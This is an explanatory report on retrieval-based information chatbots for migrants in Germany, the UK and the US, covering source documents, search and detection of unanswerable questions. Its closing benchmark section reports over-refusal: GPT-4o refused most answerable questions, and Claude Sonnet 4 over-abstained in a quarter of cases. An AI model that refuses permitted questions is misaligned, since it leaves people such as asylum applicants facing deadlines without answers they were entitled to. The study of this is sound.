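# Public information chatbots for newcomers: reliable answers, unanswerable questions and safe refusal

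## Who uses these services and how they answer questions

A public information chatbot for newcomers answers questions about a country's rules and services for people who have recently moved there, by choice or by force. Governments, cities and aid organisations run these chatbots. They usually contain a large language model, which is software that has learned to write from very large amounts of text. The operator restricts the chatbot to a set of official or vetted texts, called the source documents. This restriction matters because many users will act on what they read. But if the documents have a gap, or the software misses the right page, the user gets no answer, and a newcomer may have few other people to ask.

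### What newcomers need to know

Most of the questions are practical. The International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid organisation that runs information services for displaced people, gives these common examples: which organisations can help with finding a job, what to do when an asylum application has been pending for two years, and where a family can get free legal advice. The answers often depend on the town. *OMoS-QA* (Kleinle, Prange and Friedrich), a study of automatic question answering for migrants in Germany, describes the online information there as scattered over many websites, specific to a place, inconsistently structured and in need of regular updating.

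Answers are hard to keep up to date because both the rules and the meanings of official terms change. A reform of the European asylum system took effect on 12 June 2026, and Germany renamed the steps of its procedure to match. *Das GEAS-Anpassungsgesetz vom 28. April 2026* (Burczyk, Hilb and Kalkmann, 2026) explains that *Asylantragstellung* (making an asylum application) used to mean the formal application and now means the first request for asylum, which comes earlier. A leaflet that used the word correctly in May therefore describes the wrong step to someone reading it in July. British rules also changed that summer. According to the government's news story *Asylum appeals target launched for faster removals* (2026), the immigration tribunal has since 12 August had a target of 24 weeks for hearing certain new appeals, including those of people in asylum accommodation, compared with an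 average wait of 67 weeks.

Language is another barrier. Integreat is a free app and website on which German municipalities publish local information for newcomers. The European Commission's *Integreat* project page reports that the service had over 4.5 million page views in 2024, 62% of them in languages other than German. Learning German takes time and usually a course, but the broadcaster DW's *Germany cuts funding for integration of refugees* (2026) reports that the Interior Ministry restricted access to voluntary integration courses in February 2026 to save money. The IRC describes how Maryam, who fled Afghanistan for Italy in 2021, asked about refugee policy and the documents she needed but got no useful reply until she found an IRC site in a language she could read.

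### Why counsellors cannot meet the demand

Good counsellors know the town, follow the law and can ask clarifying questions, but there are too few of them. The German federal government funds the MBE, a counselling service for adult migrants. The service had 972 posts and 240,559 cases in 2025, according to *MBE* (2026), a factsheet by BAGFW, the federation of welfare organisations that help run the service and want more funding for it. That is about 250 cases per post, or roughly one per working day, and counsellors advised another 191,240 people alongside the main clients. Kleinle and colleagues describe overbooked counsellors and waits of weeks for an appointment. The MBE is also, in principle, only for people in their first three years in the country, as Muy notes in *Die zeitliche Begrenzung der Zuständigkeit der MBE* (2026).

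Funding for these services is shrinking. The government's draft budget cut almost €4 million from the MBE's €77.5 million. In November 2026 the German parliament's budget committee made a much larger cut to a separate service, independent counselling for people in the asylum procedure. Its funding will fall from €24.6 million to €6.5 million a year, all of it for especially vulnerable applicants. In the news agency epd's *Sachverständigenrat* (2026), Winfried Kluth, who chairs an expert council on migration, called the cut deep but understandable, given the sharp fall in asylum applications. In return, asylum seekers have gained a right to free legal information during the procedure, provided by the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees, which also decides their cases.

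The UK immigration tribunal has 139,000 open cases, more than 80,000 of them asylum and protection appeals, according to *What we know so far about the new 24-week timetable* by the advice organisation Right to Remain. Right to Remain also knows of many people going through the process without a lawyer. In the United States, Herman, Potocky and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 500 providers of refugee services for *Virtual Services and Artificial Intelligence (AI) in U.S. Refugee Service Delivery*. Of those who work directly with clients, 52% already delivered some services virtually. One in five providers reported meaningful use of AI, and more felt worried about it (38%) than hopeful (28%).

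### What a wrong answer can cost

Kleinle and colleagues name homelessness and deportation as the worst outcomes for people who cannot find their way through the procedures. The German rules on asylum appeals show how a mistake about a deadline can lead to deportation. After a simple rejection, a person has two weeks to go to court, and the appeal suspends deportation while the court decides. In all other cases, as Burczyk and colleagues explain, the limit is one week and the appeal does not automatically suspend deportation, so the person also needs to file an urgent application with the court. These cases include rejections as "manifestly unfounded", the usual result for people from countries that the law treats as safe. Someone rejected on this ground who reads "two weeks" on a phone may file on the tenth day, after the deadline has passed, and can then be deported.

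The reported cases of bad AI answers are few and milder than this. The University of Oxford's *ChatGPT / Copilot and other AI tools are not appropriate sources* describes two cases, in which an AI tool wrongly listed a funder as endorsed for one visa and wrongly placed a job on the shortage list for another. Both people were disappointed. The law firm MFMac (2026) got answers that could have led the spouse of a British citizen to apply for citizenship too early, overstay and have to spend 12 months outside the country. The firm sells immigration advice, so it has an interest in showing that AI answers are unreliable, and neither source reports how often such errors happen. Both sources also concern general-purpose tools, which no operator has restricted to vetted documents.

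A chatbot's refusal to answer can do as much harm as a wrong answer. A person who has one week to appeal will miss the deadline if the chatbot only apologises and offers an appointment with a counsellor in three weeks.

### The services

Frag Integreat ("Ask Integreat") is the chat assistant of the Integreat platform. Just under ten local authorities tried it from September 2025, and since February 2026 any municipality on the platform has been able to switch it on. According to Integreat (2026), it answers only from the pages of the user's chosen municipality, and only if those pages cover the question. The organisation behind the platform, Tür an Tür – Digitalfabrik, also funded *OMoS-QA*'s lead author.

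Signpost is the International Rescue Committee's network of information websites and social media channels, where local teams publish checked information and reply to messages. The International Rescue Committee (2026) reports that it has reached more than 20 million users in nearly 30 countries and more than 25 languages. Signpost has mostly used AI to suggest replies to its human moderators. An earlier Signpost FAQ for its teams said that building a bot to answer clients directly would not be safe without much more development and testing.

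ALMA, which the International Rescue Committee (2025) launched in November 2025, answers clients directly over WhatsApp in Dari/Farsi, English, Spanish and Swahili. It helps newcomers to the United States with benefits, work, housing and documents.

GOV.UK Chat is for the whole British public, including newcomers. Users of the GOV.UK phone app can ask it a question instead of searching some 80,000 pages of government guidance. According to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions in the weeks after a quiet release on 26 March 2026. They asked most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits.

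### One question, step by step

These services typically use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches for relevant passages and a language model then writes an answer from them. A woman in a German town might ask, "How long do I have to appeal my asylum decision?"

1. The question arrives. A guardrail, meaning a separate automatic check, may look at it before anything else does. GOV.UK Chat, for instance, filters out personal information at some point in the process.
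2. The system searches the source documents. Frag Integreat searches by meaning, so a page headed "Going to court after a negative decision" can come up although it shares hardly a word with the question.
3. The system takes the few passages that match best and hands them to the language model, together with the question and an instruction to answer from these passages alone.
4. The model drafts an answer. If a passage contains both German time limits, a good draft gives both and explains which applies when. A bad draft gives only the two weeks.
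5. A second guardrail compares the draft with the passages and stops it if it contains claims that they do not back. The name for such a draft is an unsupported answer.
6. The user gets the answer, ideally with links to the pages behind it. Or the system abstains, which means that it decides not to answer, and the user sees a refusal. In the design that Kleinle and colleagues sketch, the refusal comes with an offer to connect the user to a human counsellor.

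Not every service has every step, and early errors tend to persist through the later ones. If the search returns a page from before the June reform, the model can summarise it accurately and the guardrail in step 5 will approve the summary, because it compares the draft with that page's text and not with the current law.

### Kinds of question

The woman's question has no single answer, and the UK version is more complicated. People in the UK have 14 days from the date the Home Office sent its letter to get the appeal form to the tribunal, according to the form itself (First-tier Tribunal (Immigration and Asylum Chamber), *Appeal an immigration or asylum decision*, 2026). People abroad have 28 days from the day they received the letter or, if they had to leave the UK before appealing, from the day they left. The time limit restarts after an administrative review. Right to Remain (2026), in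 a guide for people without a lawyer, gives the limit as 14 days from the refusal decision, which is easier to read, but someone could take it to mean 14 days from the day the letter arrived.

Small changes to the question, or to the page that the search finds, put it in a different category:

| Kind of question | Example | What makes it so |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | "How long do I have to appeal a simple rejection?" | The page gives the limit: two weeks |
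| Unanswerable | The same question | The page mentions appeals but gives no time limit |
| Ambiguous | "How long do I have to appeal?" | The page gives two limits, and the user has not mentioned the kind of rejection |
| Out of scope | "Which party has the best asylum policy?" | The operator does not want the service to answer this, whatever its documents contain |
| Request for personal advice | "Should I appeal or go home?" | The answer takes a judgement about one person's case |

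Whether a question is answerable depends on the document used to answer it. If a town's page omits a time limit set by statute, a question about that limit is unanswerable from the page until an editor adds a sentence stating it. The operator decides which questions are in scope, and adding a page doesn't change that decision.

The operators are strictest about personal advice. GOV.UK Chat does not attempt to give advice, and ALMA provides no legal advice, according to the International Rescue Committee's *Meet Alma* page. This caution is older than chatbots. The tribunal's telephone helpline cannot give legal advice either, and German law regulates who may offer official immigration counselling. But users do not limit their questions to general information. Under the GDS launch post, one person asked whether a citizenship form needs the applicant's photo or the referee's, which guidance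 can answer. Another gave a passport number and a visa application number and asked staff to find out why an e-visa would not link to an account, which no source document could explain.

### Copied answers and written answers

RAG systems write new text, whereas extractive systems show sentences copied from the source document. Kleinle and colleagues chose extraction because they considered invented facts unacceptable in this setting. Their models select whole sentences, which are more complete and easier to read than fragments.

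A system that only copies sentences from its sources cannot invent wording, but it can still mislead people. If it shows the sentence with the two-week limit and leaves out the next one, about all other cases, the quotation is accurate but the reader may lose the chance to appeal. A system that writes its own answers can combine information from two pages and put official language into plain words, which copying cannot do, but it may add something that the source does not contain. Frag Integreat and GOV.UK Chat both write their answers and link to the pages they used.

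### Precision, recall and F1

Tests of these systems routinely use three measures. Suppose a test set contains 10 unanswerable questions, and the system flags 8 questions as unanswerable, 6 of them correctly.

Precision is the share of flags that are right: 6 out of 8, or 75%. Recall is the share of the unanswerable questions that the system caught: 6 out of 10, or 60%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

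$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. With a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%, the ordinary average is 55%, while F1 is 18%.

The two kinds of error affect different users. If the system abstains whenever it flags a question, the 2 wrong flags lead it to refuse questions that the documents could answer. The 4 unanswerable questions it missed go on to the model, which may write answers that the documents don't support. Accuracy alone would obscure most of this. If the test set has 100 questions, the system handles 94 correctly, but a system that never flags anything still gets 90.

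For extracted sentences, precision is the share of displayed sentences that belong to the answer, and recall is the share of the answer's sentences that the system displays. Kleinle and colleagues want high precision for sentences, so that users see little irrelevant text, and high recall for unanswerable questions, so that the system misses few of them. They accept lower recall for sentences and lower precision for unanswerable questions in return. For the woman with the asylum decision, low sentence recall could mean that she sees the two-week limit but not the one-week limit that applies to her.

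## Source documents and the search for the right passage

The woman with the rejected asylum application will only see the one-week limit if a source document contains it and the search finds the right part of that document. The operator prepares for this before anyone asks a question by picking the pages, cutting them into passages and building a search index. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs GOV.UK Chat, has published enough of the chatbot's design for readers to follow a page through these steps.

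### Choosing the pages

The GOV.UK website has more than 700,000 pages, and GOV.UK Chat searches a fraction of them. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the UK technology department's public record of the system from October 2025, put the number at about 100,000, compared with some 80,000 at the 2026 launch. The filter works on whole documents, using their metadata (labels such as document type and date). Its main purpose is to keep out personal data, and its second is to remove content that doesn't suit a chatbot. The developers set the permitted document types in a configuration file, according to their own documentation, *Which GOV.UK Content is used in Chat Search?*

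Whenever someone publishes or changes a page, the publishing system sends a copy to the chatbot's index. According to *Message Queue consumption*, another page of the documentation, the software then checks that it does not already hold a newer version and updates the page's passages. If the page is not in English, or an editor has withdrawn it, the software deletes its passages. When an update causes an error that the developers did not foresee, the software drops the update without retrying, so an old version can stay in the index until a developer intervenes.

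### Splitting pages without losing the conditions

A long page covers many subjects, so the software splits it into smaller pieces, called chunks. GOV.UK Chat splits pages at their headings, which in October 2025 produced roughly 700,000 chunks, about seven per page. The team considered Google's ready-made search service, but its automatic splitting could only be set by size. *Suitability of using Search API V2 for retrieval* (2025) records the decision against it, because GOV.UK Chat's own chunks vary in length with the content and let an answer link to the exact part of a page. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the language model receives each chunk with the page's description and the headings above it.

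The headings matter because most official rules have conditions, such as age, residence status or income. For example, a town's page on nursery fees might have a section called "Families on asylum seekers' benefits" that begins "You do not pay fees." Without its heading, the sentence seems to apply to every parent in town.

Keeping the headings solves only part of this, because conditions are often elsewhere on the page. If the income limit is in the opening paragraph and the age limit is in a section called "Who can apply", a chunk about the benefit amount will reach the model without either. The model can then write an answer that matches the passage but is wrong for the person asking, even though the search found the right page.

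A chatbot can search short passages and then give the model the full documents that contain them. The public-service assistant in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) indexes single paragraphs and titles but retrieves whole documents, at most three per question. This keeps a condition at the top of a page together with the rule it applies to further down. However, the model then has to pick the relevant lines out of much more text.

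Editors can also state the conditions on a page more plainly. Microsoft's Copilot used to answer that anyone letting out a holiday home needs an energy rating of E or higher, although this depends on several factors. In a reply to a reader of *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Di Tunno and Starr, 2026), Di Tunno reports that Copilot's answer became more accurate after the UK's Department for Business and Trade (DBT) published a page listing the rules for that task. This is a single before-and-after comparison, so some other change may explain the improvement.

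### Searching by meaning and by keyword

To search by meaning, an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. GOV.UK Chat uses Amazon's Titan model for this. When a question comes in, the same model turns it into a vector too, and the system picks the chunks whose vectors are nearest. A common measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between question $q$ and passage $d$:

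$$\text{similarity}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\| \, \|d\|}$$

If each vector had two numbers instead of hundreds or thousands, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. A passage at (4, −3) would score 0 against the same question. Some passage is always the nearest, so the search always returns something unless the operator sets a minimum score.

Keyword search scores passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. It's poor at paraphrase but good at form numbers, names of offices and legal terms. Hybrid search runs both and merges the two ranked lists. Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Healthier LLMs*, tested all three on 687 documents of UK public health guidance with 7,929 questions. Their merging formula gives each passage the score

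$$R = \alpha \, \frac{1}{60 + r_{\text{meaning}}} + (1 - \alpha) \, \frac{1}{60 + r_{\text{keyword}}}$$

where $r$ is the passage's place in each list and $\alpha$ is the weight of the search by meaning. With equal weights, a passage in 8th place by meaning and 1st by keyword scores about 0.0155. It overtakes a passage in 2nd and 30th place, which scores about 0.0136.

Hybrid search beat search by meaning for all eight embedding models. The best model put the right passage first for 76% of the questions on its own and for 80% in the hybrid version, while a much weaker one went from 27% to 63%. Keyword search alone put the right passage first for 65%, better than several of the embedding models. The right chunk ranked much lower when it was longer than 700 to 800 words, though it usually stayed in the top results.

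These results probably overstate how well keyword search would work for newcomers. A language model wrote the questions from the chunks, so question and passage are likely to share words, whereas a newcomer may not know the official term or may ask in another language. Every question also had its answer somewhere in the documents. There is less evidence on newcomers' own questions. TU Dortmund's *Prototype*, on the forerunner of Frag Integreat, mentions tests of several databases and ways of splitting text but gives no results.

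GOV.UK Chat searches by meaning. GDS has experimented with hybrid search, and its published design doesn't include it, though work on retrieval continues.

### Re-ranking by type and date

The passage that best matches a question is not always reliable. A two-year-old press release about a new fee may match a question about fees better than the guidance does. GOV.UK Chat therefore re-ranks its search results. GDS reviewed every document type on the site and gave each a weight, so that more current and more relevant types rank higher.

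GDS's post does not list the weights, but GOV.UK's older keyword search shows how such a scheme can work. *Relevancy*, the documentation for that search, describes how the software multiplies a page's text score by other factors. One factor boosts new announcements, and the boost fades moderately for two months and then quickly. Another lowers the ranking of pages labelled "historic". The date factor applies only to announcements, which is sensible because guidance can be five years old and still correct.

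### The Bern prototype

The City of Bern tested a system on a much smaller set of documents. A team at Bern University of Applied Sciences built it between September 2024 and January 2025 for city staff, who answer questions about the law on foreign nationals and migration. The university's *Open Source Chatbot Resident Services* reports a collection of 296 documents with 3,932 pages. All the models are freely available and can run on the city's servers. The system searches by keyword and by meaning, a separate model re-ranks the results, and the language model Llama 3.3 writes the answer from the best seven passages.

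A lawyer on the project team found the answers largely correct, with precise references, and praised the way the system connected different documents. But in the automatic evaluation, the search had a recall of 0.73, so on average it missed about a quarter of the relevant passages. The answers scored 0.92 for faithfulness, meaning that they mostly kept to the passages the model received. A faithful answer can still leave out an exception that the search missed.

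City staff were less impressed with this prototype, according to *Chancen und Grenzen eines Chatbots* (Ott and Stotz, 2025), which presented the city's evaluation of it and a rival that used OpenAI's models. Staff found both easy to use but not useful enough. Some answers were wrong, incomplete or imprecise, and because staff had to check them, they saved no time. The presentation reports these complaints for the two chatbots together, so the open-source one may have done better or worse than the other. The project team still recommended developing the open-source chatbot further, partly because it shows the legal passages it cites, with page numbers.

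The lawyer and the staff were judging different things. An answer can be legally sound and still not help someone at a counter, and staff also complained that the chatbots took too little account of internal procedures. The staff's verdict is probably the better guide for a service aimed at newcomers, because trained officials had to check the answers before using them, and newcomers are much less able to do that.

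### Three reasons why the right answer is missing

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The documents lack the answer | None of the town's pages gives the appeal deadline | Write the missing text or add a document |
| The search misses the answer | A page gives the deadline, but the search returns three other pages | Improve the search or the splitting, or link the question to the page by hand |
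| The passage is out of date or applies to another town | The search returns a deadline from before a reform | Update or remove the old page, or restrict the search to the user's town |

The language model cannot distinguish a missing page from a page that the search missed. Suppose one town has a page on appeal deadlines and another does not. If the search in the first town misses that page, the model may receive the same question and the same three irrelevant passages in both towns, so its output cannot reliably differ. The same limit applies to any classifier that judges from the passages whether a question is answerable. The honest wording for a refusal is therefore "I did not find this" rather than "our pages do not cover this". The refusal is correct in the town without the page and needless in the other, and only a further search of the whole collection, by software or by a person,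 can show which case applies.

GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of in-scope questions, according to the Government Digital Service (GDS) in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The published figures don't show how much of the remaining 12% comes from gaps in the guidance and how much from the search. GDS noticed that the phrasing of some questions had left users without an answer, and it now has the chatbot ask clarifying questions.

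When the search is at fault, a small service can add fixes for individual questions, an option that a large service lacks. *Marcel* (2025) describes an assistant for university applicants. Its administrators can steer the search with a list of frequently asked questions that point to particular entries, which worked better than standard search by meaning or hybrid search. A town with a few hundred pages could do the same for its fifty most common questions. GDS rules out such fixes because its improvements have to work across all government guidance.

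Out-of-date passages are more dangerous, because the user gets an answer and has no reason to doubt it. Di Tunno and Starr describe a Google search for the cost of setting up a charity. The AI overview above the results gave £40 by post or £13 online, but since 1 February 2026 the fees for registering a company have been £124 by post and £100 online. The main GOV.UK page had the right figures, but the overview drew on an unmaintained page that matched the question more closely because it mentioned charities. A chatbot with a filtered index is less likely to make this mistake than a search of the open web, but the filter still has to exclude the old page.

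DBT searched for such pages by looking for guidance with no owner, no update in five years and fewer than 11 views in that time, and found 150. It redirected them instead of adding a warning banner, since participants in earlier user research had skipped over banners. It is testing a plan to review some of its newer pages at least every six months. Wilson (2026) explains in *Content isn’t static* that old pages stay online because it's often unclear who is responsible for them after government reorganisations, and because people hesitate to remove something they did not write.

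Frag Integreat uses only pages from the user's chosen municipality, which prevents it from giving one town's office hours to a resident of another. But if a town has no page on a national rule, the rule is missing for everyone there, even if the neighbouring town explains it well. Integreat's nationwide text templates, which the European Commission mentions, can fill some of these gaps.

### Finding the gaps

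Operators can learn from users' questions what their pages lack. An editor can take each unanswered question from the log and look for the answer on the site by hand. If the answer is there, the search needs work. Otherwise, someone has to write the answer. Frag Integreat makes this easier for towns that use its counselling function. According to Integreat, advisers who take over a conversation can see why the system used or excluded a particular page.

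The log has gaps, though. A question that received an outdated answer counts as answered. GOV.UK Chat also rejects, and does not store, any question in which it detects a phone number, an email address or a card number.

Khalil (2025), in *Information on Integration*, analysed 11.8 million visit records from the Integreat platform, covering May 2018 to May 2024. Pages on opening hours and on getting around drew many visits, but many districts had no such pages. Where a district covered a topic, more content on it was associated with more engagement, though the strength of the association varied by topic. This does not prove that adding pages attracts readers, since districts may write most about what people already ask for.

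Integreat (2026) tells local authorities that the study shows timely and complete content has a major effect on usage and satisfaction. The link between content and engagement gives some support to the claim about completeness. But the logs contain only the address of each page, the time of the visit and details of the browser and device, so they cannot show whether a page was up to date or whether the reader was satisfied. Timeliness surely still matters, as the charity fees show.

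Integreat advises authorities to name people responsible for the content and to review it at fixed intervals, for example every quarter. However, in a 2024 survey that Khalil cites, 58.3% of the administrations spent less than four hours a week updating content, and only 10% spent more than eight. The average regional version was available in about six languages, so changing one opening time could require six corrections.

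## Detecting that a document does not answer the question

Even a town with complete, up-to-date pages will get questions that those pages do not answer. The search still returns the nearest passages, so the system has to detect that the answer is missing before the language model writes one. Kleinle and colleagues built their OMoS-QA test to measure how well models do this. A model gets a question and a document, and has to find the sentences that answer the question or report that there are none.

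### Building OMoS-QA

The team first tried to collect questions from people. *Multilingual Question Answering in a German Migration Context Using Neural Methods* (Kleinle, 2024), the master's thesis behind the joint paper, describes an online form that asked staff and volunteers in migration work for questions, answers and sources. In more than two months, the form received 287 views and 36 entries. A third of the entries had only a keyword, such as "Deutschkurs" (German course), in place of a question. The team gave up on the form and had a language model write the questions.

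The documents came from the Integreat pages of Munich and two southern German districts, as they stood on 2 February 2024. Mixtral-8x7B wrote two sets of questions for each document. For the first set, it read the whole text and wrote three questions that the text could answer. For the second, it reduced the text to a topic of at most three words, such as "domestic violence support", and wrote three questions from the topic alone, in the role of a newcomer looking for help. Kleinle used the second method to get plausible questions that the page might not answer, and checked all the questions by hand, correcting or removing bad ones.

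People supplied the answers. A total of 238 volunteers ticked the sentences that helped to answer a question, or a separate box to confirm that the text had no answer. For 1,744 questions, the team got annotations from two different people. It measured their agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of sentences that both people picked by the number that at least one of them picked:

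$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one volunteer picks sentences 4, 5 and 6 and the other picks 5, 6 and 7, they share two of four sentences, so the index is 0.5. Volunteers often disagreed only about how much context belongs to an answer, so the team also counted a sentence as agreed when only one volunteer had picked it, provided it adjoined the shared sentences and was at most three sentences away. This raises the index in the example to 1. The team then dropped every question with an index below 0.5, which left 906 questions, or 52%.

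This filter removed the most difficult cases. When one volunteer found an answer and the other found none, the index was 0 and the question was dropped. According to Kleinle's figures, this happened to 380 of the 1,744 questions, more than one in five. A live service can't drop such questions, so the same models would probably do worse with real users than on OMoS-QA.

The paper gives the number of unanswerable questions, out of 906, as 165 in its text and 174 in its table. The correct number is almost certainly 174, because the table's subtotals add up to it and the thesis gives it in both its text and its table. All but four of the 174 came from the three-word topics, so most are near misses, where the page is about the right subject but lacks the fact that the question asks for.

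### Inferred and explicit detection

The team set aside 252 of the questions for testing, 55 of them unanswerable. Every question and document exists in German and in English, with one version machine-translated. The researchers compared two ways of getting a verdict from a model:

- In inferred detection, the model receives the document with numbered sentences and lists the numbers of those that answer the question. If the list is empty, the software records the question as unanswerable.
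- In explicit detection, the model receives the same question and document and replies only whether the document contains an answer, yes or no.

The paper reports precision and recall, which are easier to picture as counts. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, had a recall of 67.3% with inferred detection in German, so it caught 37 of the 55 unanswerable questions. Its precision was 69.8%, so those 37 were 69.8% of everything it flagged. It must have flagged 53 questions, and 16 of the flags were wrong. The other results convert in the same way:

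| Model and method | German: caught, of 55 | German: wrongly flagged, of 197 | English: caught, of 55 | English: wrongly flagged, of 197 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, inferred | 37 | 16 | 35 | 12 |
| Llama-3-70B, inferred, with five examples | 43 | 20 | 40 | 22 |
| Llama-3-70B, explicit | 46 | 32 | 43 | 26 |
| Mistral-7B, inferred | 8 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B, inferred, with five examples | 49 | 119 | 40 | 92 |
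| DeBERTa, inferred | 36 | 28 | 38 | 26 |
| DeBERTa, explicit | 24 | 8 | 30 | 10 |

Asking Llama-3-70B directly caught nine more unanswerable questions in German but doubled the wrong flags from 16 to 32. A likely reason is that one loosely related sentence is enough to make the list non-empty, whereas the direct question makes the model judge the document as a whole. Putting five worked examples into the prompt (three answerable, two not) gave a better trade-off, catching six more unanswerable questions while adding only four wrong flags. The team did not try combining the examples with the direct question, an obvious next step.

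Results for the small model Mistral-7B show why recall alone is a poor guide. With five examples, it caught 49 of the 55 unanswerable questions in German, more than any other model in the study, but it also flagged 119 of the 197 answerable ones (60%). This was partly due to formatting, because the software counted any reply it could not read as "unanswerable", and Kleinle reports that only 43% of Mistral-7B's German replies in this setting followed the requested pattern.

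Unlike Llama, DeBERTa sorts text into categories instead of writing it. It is also much smaller, with 0.4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to Llama's 70 billion. The team trained one version to judge each sentence together with the three sentences before and after it, and another to judge the whole document at once. The sentence version did respectably for its size. The whole-document version missed more than half of the unanswerable German questions, and Kleinle gives two plausible reasons. It had only 461 training questions, 81 of them unanswerable, while the sentence version learned from 11,812 sentences. The software also cut off long documents, so some training examples were labelled "answerable" even though the answer had been removed.

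### What generated questions leave out

Mixtral wrote short, simple, one-part questions, as prompted, and almost half of them use the word "what". Real users also type keywords, misspell words and ask two things at once. Kleinle lists such inputs, along with ambiguous questions, as gaps in the data. Mixtral was also one of the models compared, and it may have had an advantage on questions it had written.

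The wording of a question may also reveal its label. Of the 174 unanswerable questions, 170 came from three-word topics, compared with only 296 of the 732 answerable ones. Questions written from a topic are likely to sound more general than questions written from a full text. A detector that flagged every topic-based question, without reading any document, would catch those 170 unanswerable questions with a precision of 36%. Llama-3-70B was not trained on the data, so it had little chance to learn this shortcut, but DeBERTa could have learned some of it.

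Precision also depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. In the German test that share is 22%, but an operator's own share may be quite different. Suppose that a town's pages answer 95% of incoming questions, and that explicit detection with Llama-3-70B has the same error rates there as in the test. Of 1,000 questions, 50 are unanswerable, and the model flags about 42 of them. It also flags about 154 of the 950 answerable ones. Its precision is therefore 21%, compared with 59% in the test, and about four in five flags are wrong.

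Finally, the model in the test always receives the one full document paired with the question, rather than a few short passages from a search.

### Newer models and near misses

All of these models are several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Newer results cover other subjects and are mostly in English. *MÖVE* (2026), a collection of tests for language models in the German public sector, notes that German question-answering data for fields such as public administration is largely absent.

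Newer models rarely fail to recognise that a question is unanswerable when the passages have nothing to do with it. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) tested three models on questions paired with five irrelevant documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 31B recognised that the question was unanswerable in more than 99% of cases, and the small GPT-5 nano in 94%. But a search over a town's pages will rarely return five irrelevant documents. Someone who asks about the deadline for an appeal will get pages about appeals, whether or not they mention the deadline.

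In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested 27 models on near misses of this kind, using questions about the video game Minecraft. Because the game keeps adding items, they could let the models search a wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025 and ask about things that the wiki documented only later. They wrote 300 such questions, plus 700 that the old wiki does answer. One of the unanswerable questions is how many armour points copper horse armour gives. The old pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, but not copper.

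Gemma 4 31B replied that the text did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B said that copper horse armour is not a recognised item and would therefore give 0 points, when the right answer is 4. Thakur and colleagues call Qwen's reply a premise denial, because the model treats something it cannot check as false, and they count it as a failure. For newcomers, a premise denial could be worse than getting no answer. If a new residence permit was introduced last month and the pages don't mention it yet, a chatbot that says it doesn't exist may stop an eligible person from applying.

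With passages from a single search, models responded that they lacked the answer significantly more often than without a search in 38 of 40 configurations (a model with its step-by-step "thinking" mode on or off). More elaborate retrieval undid some of this gain. When models could request up to two more rounds of search, they gave this response less often than after a single search in 30 of the 40 configurations, and in only 46% of cases on average. Retrieving ten passages instead of five, rewriting the query and re-ranking the results also made detection worse. A likely explanation is that a better search finds passages that look more like an answer. An operator who improves the search should therefore test detection again, because the change may help with answerable questions but hurt with unanswerable ones.

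Background details in a question can also make a model less likely to indicate that the answer is missing. Each question in DeclineCraft follows a short story, such as a player riding a horse across the plains. For 71% of the unanswerable questions, the search returned at least one passage that matched the story but not the missing fact. Without the story, all ten models tested this way indicated more often that the answer was missing. Newcomers may well begin with background too, such as how long they have lived in Germany, how many children they have and which permit they hold. The search would then return pages about each of these details, and a model may treat them as evidence.

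Larger models gave more accurate answers in this test, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with how often a model reported that an answer was missing. An operator therefore cannot rely on a larger or newer model to fix the problem. These results apply only in part to a service like Frag Integreat, which answers only from its own pages, because the models in DeclineCraft could draw on what they had learned in training. A strict instruction to use only the supplied pages makes a model decline more often, including when those pages contain the answer.

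Other studies found that search makes models less willing to abstain, which seems to contradict DeclineCraft. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave nine models a search tool. On average, the share of answerable questions they answered correctly rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions on which they correctly abstained fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of these unanswerable questions ask about the future, rest on a false assumption or are too vague, like "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state. No page will settle them, and more searching gives a model more material for a guess. In DeclineCraft, by contrast, the fact exists but is missing from the pages, and a list of four kinds of armour that leaves out copper hints at this. The models Xie and colleagues tested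 also abstained more often when the search results included evidence that the question had no answer.

The models did poorly on vague questions, such as a newcomer's "How long do I have to appeal?" They abstained correctly on 28% of these questions without search and 22% with search.

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) creates unanswerable cases by editing answerable ones. It uses 176 kinds of edit, such as deleting a key fact, adding a contradiction or making a name ambiguous. It also includes slight edits that leave the question answerable, to catch models that refuse too readily. Of more than 30 models, Claude Sonnet 4 had the best refusal score with a single document, at 73.0%. With several documents, DeepSeek-R1 scored best at 47.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 dropped to 36.1%. These scores count a refusal as correct only if the model also names the right reason, so they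 understate how often the models noticed that something was wrong. In the single-document test, for instance, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the cases it should have refused, but it also refused over 60% of the answerable questions.

Such excess caution varies a lot between models of the same generation. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), which tests models in Japanese and English, Claude Sonnet 4 had an over-abstention rate of 26%, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude was also the model that detected every contradiction between sources. Many of the others relied on one source without comparing it with the rest.

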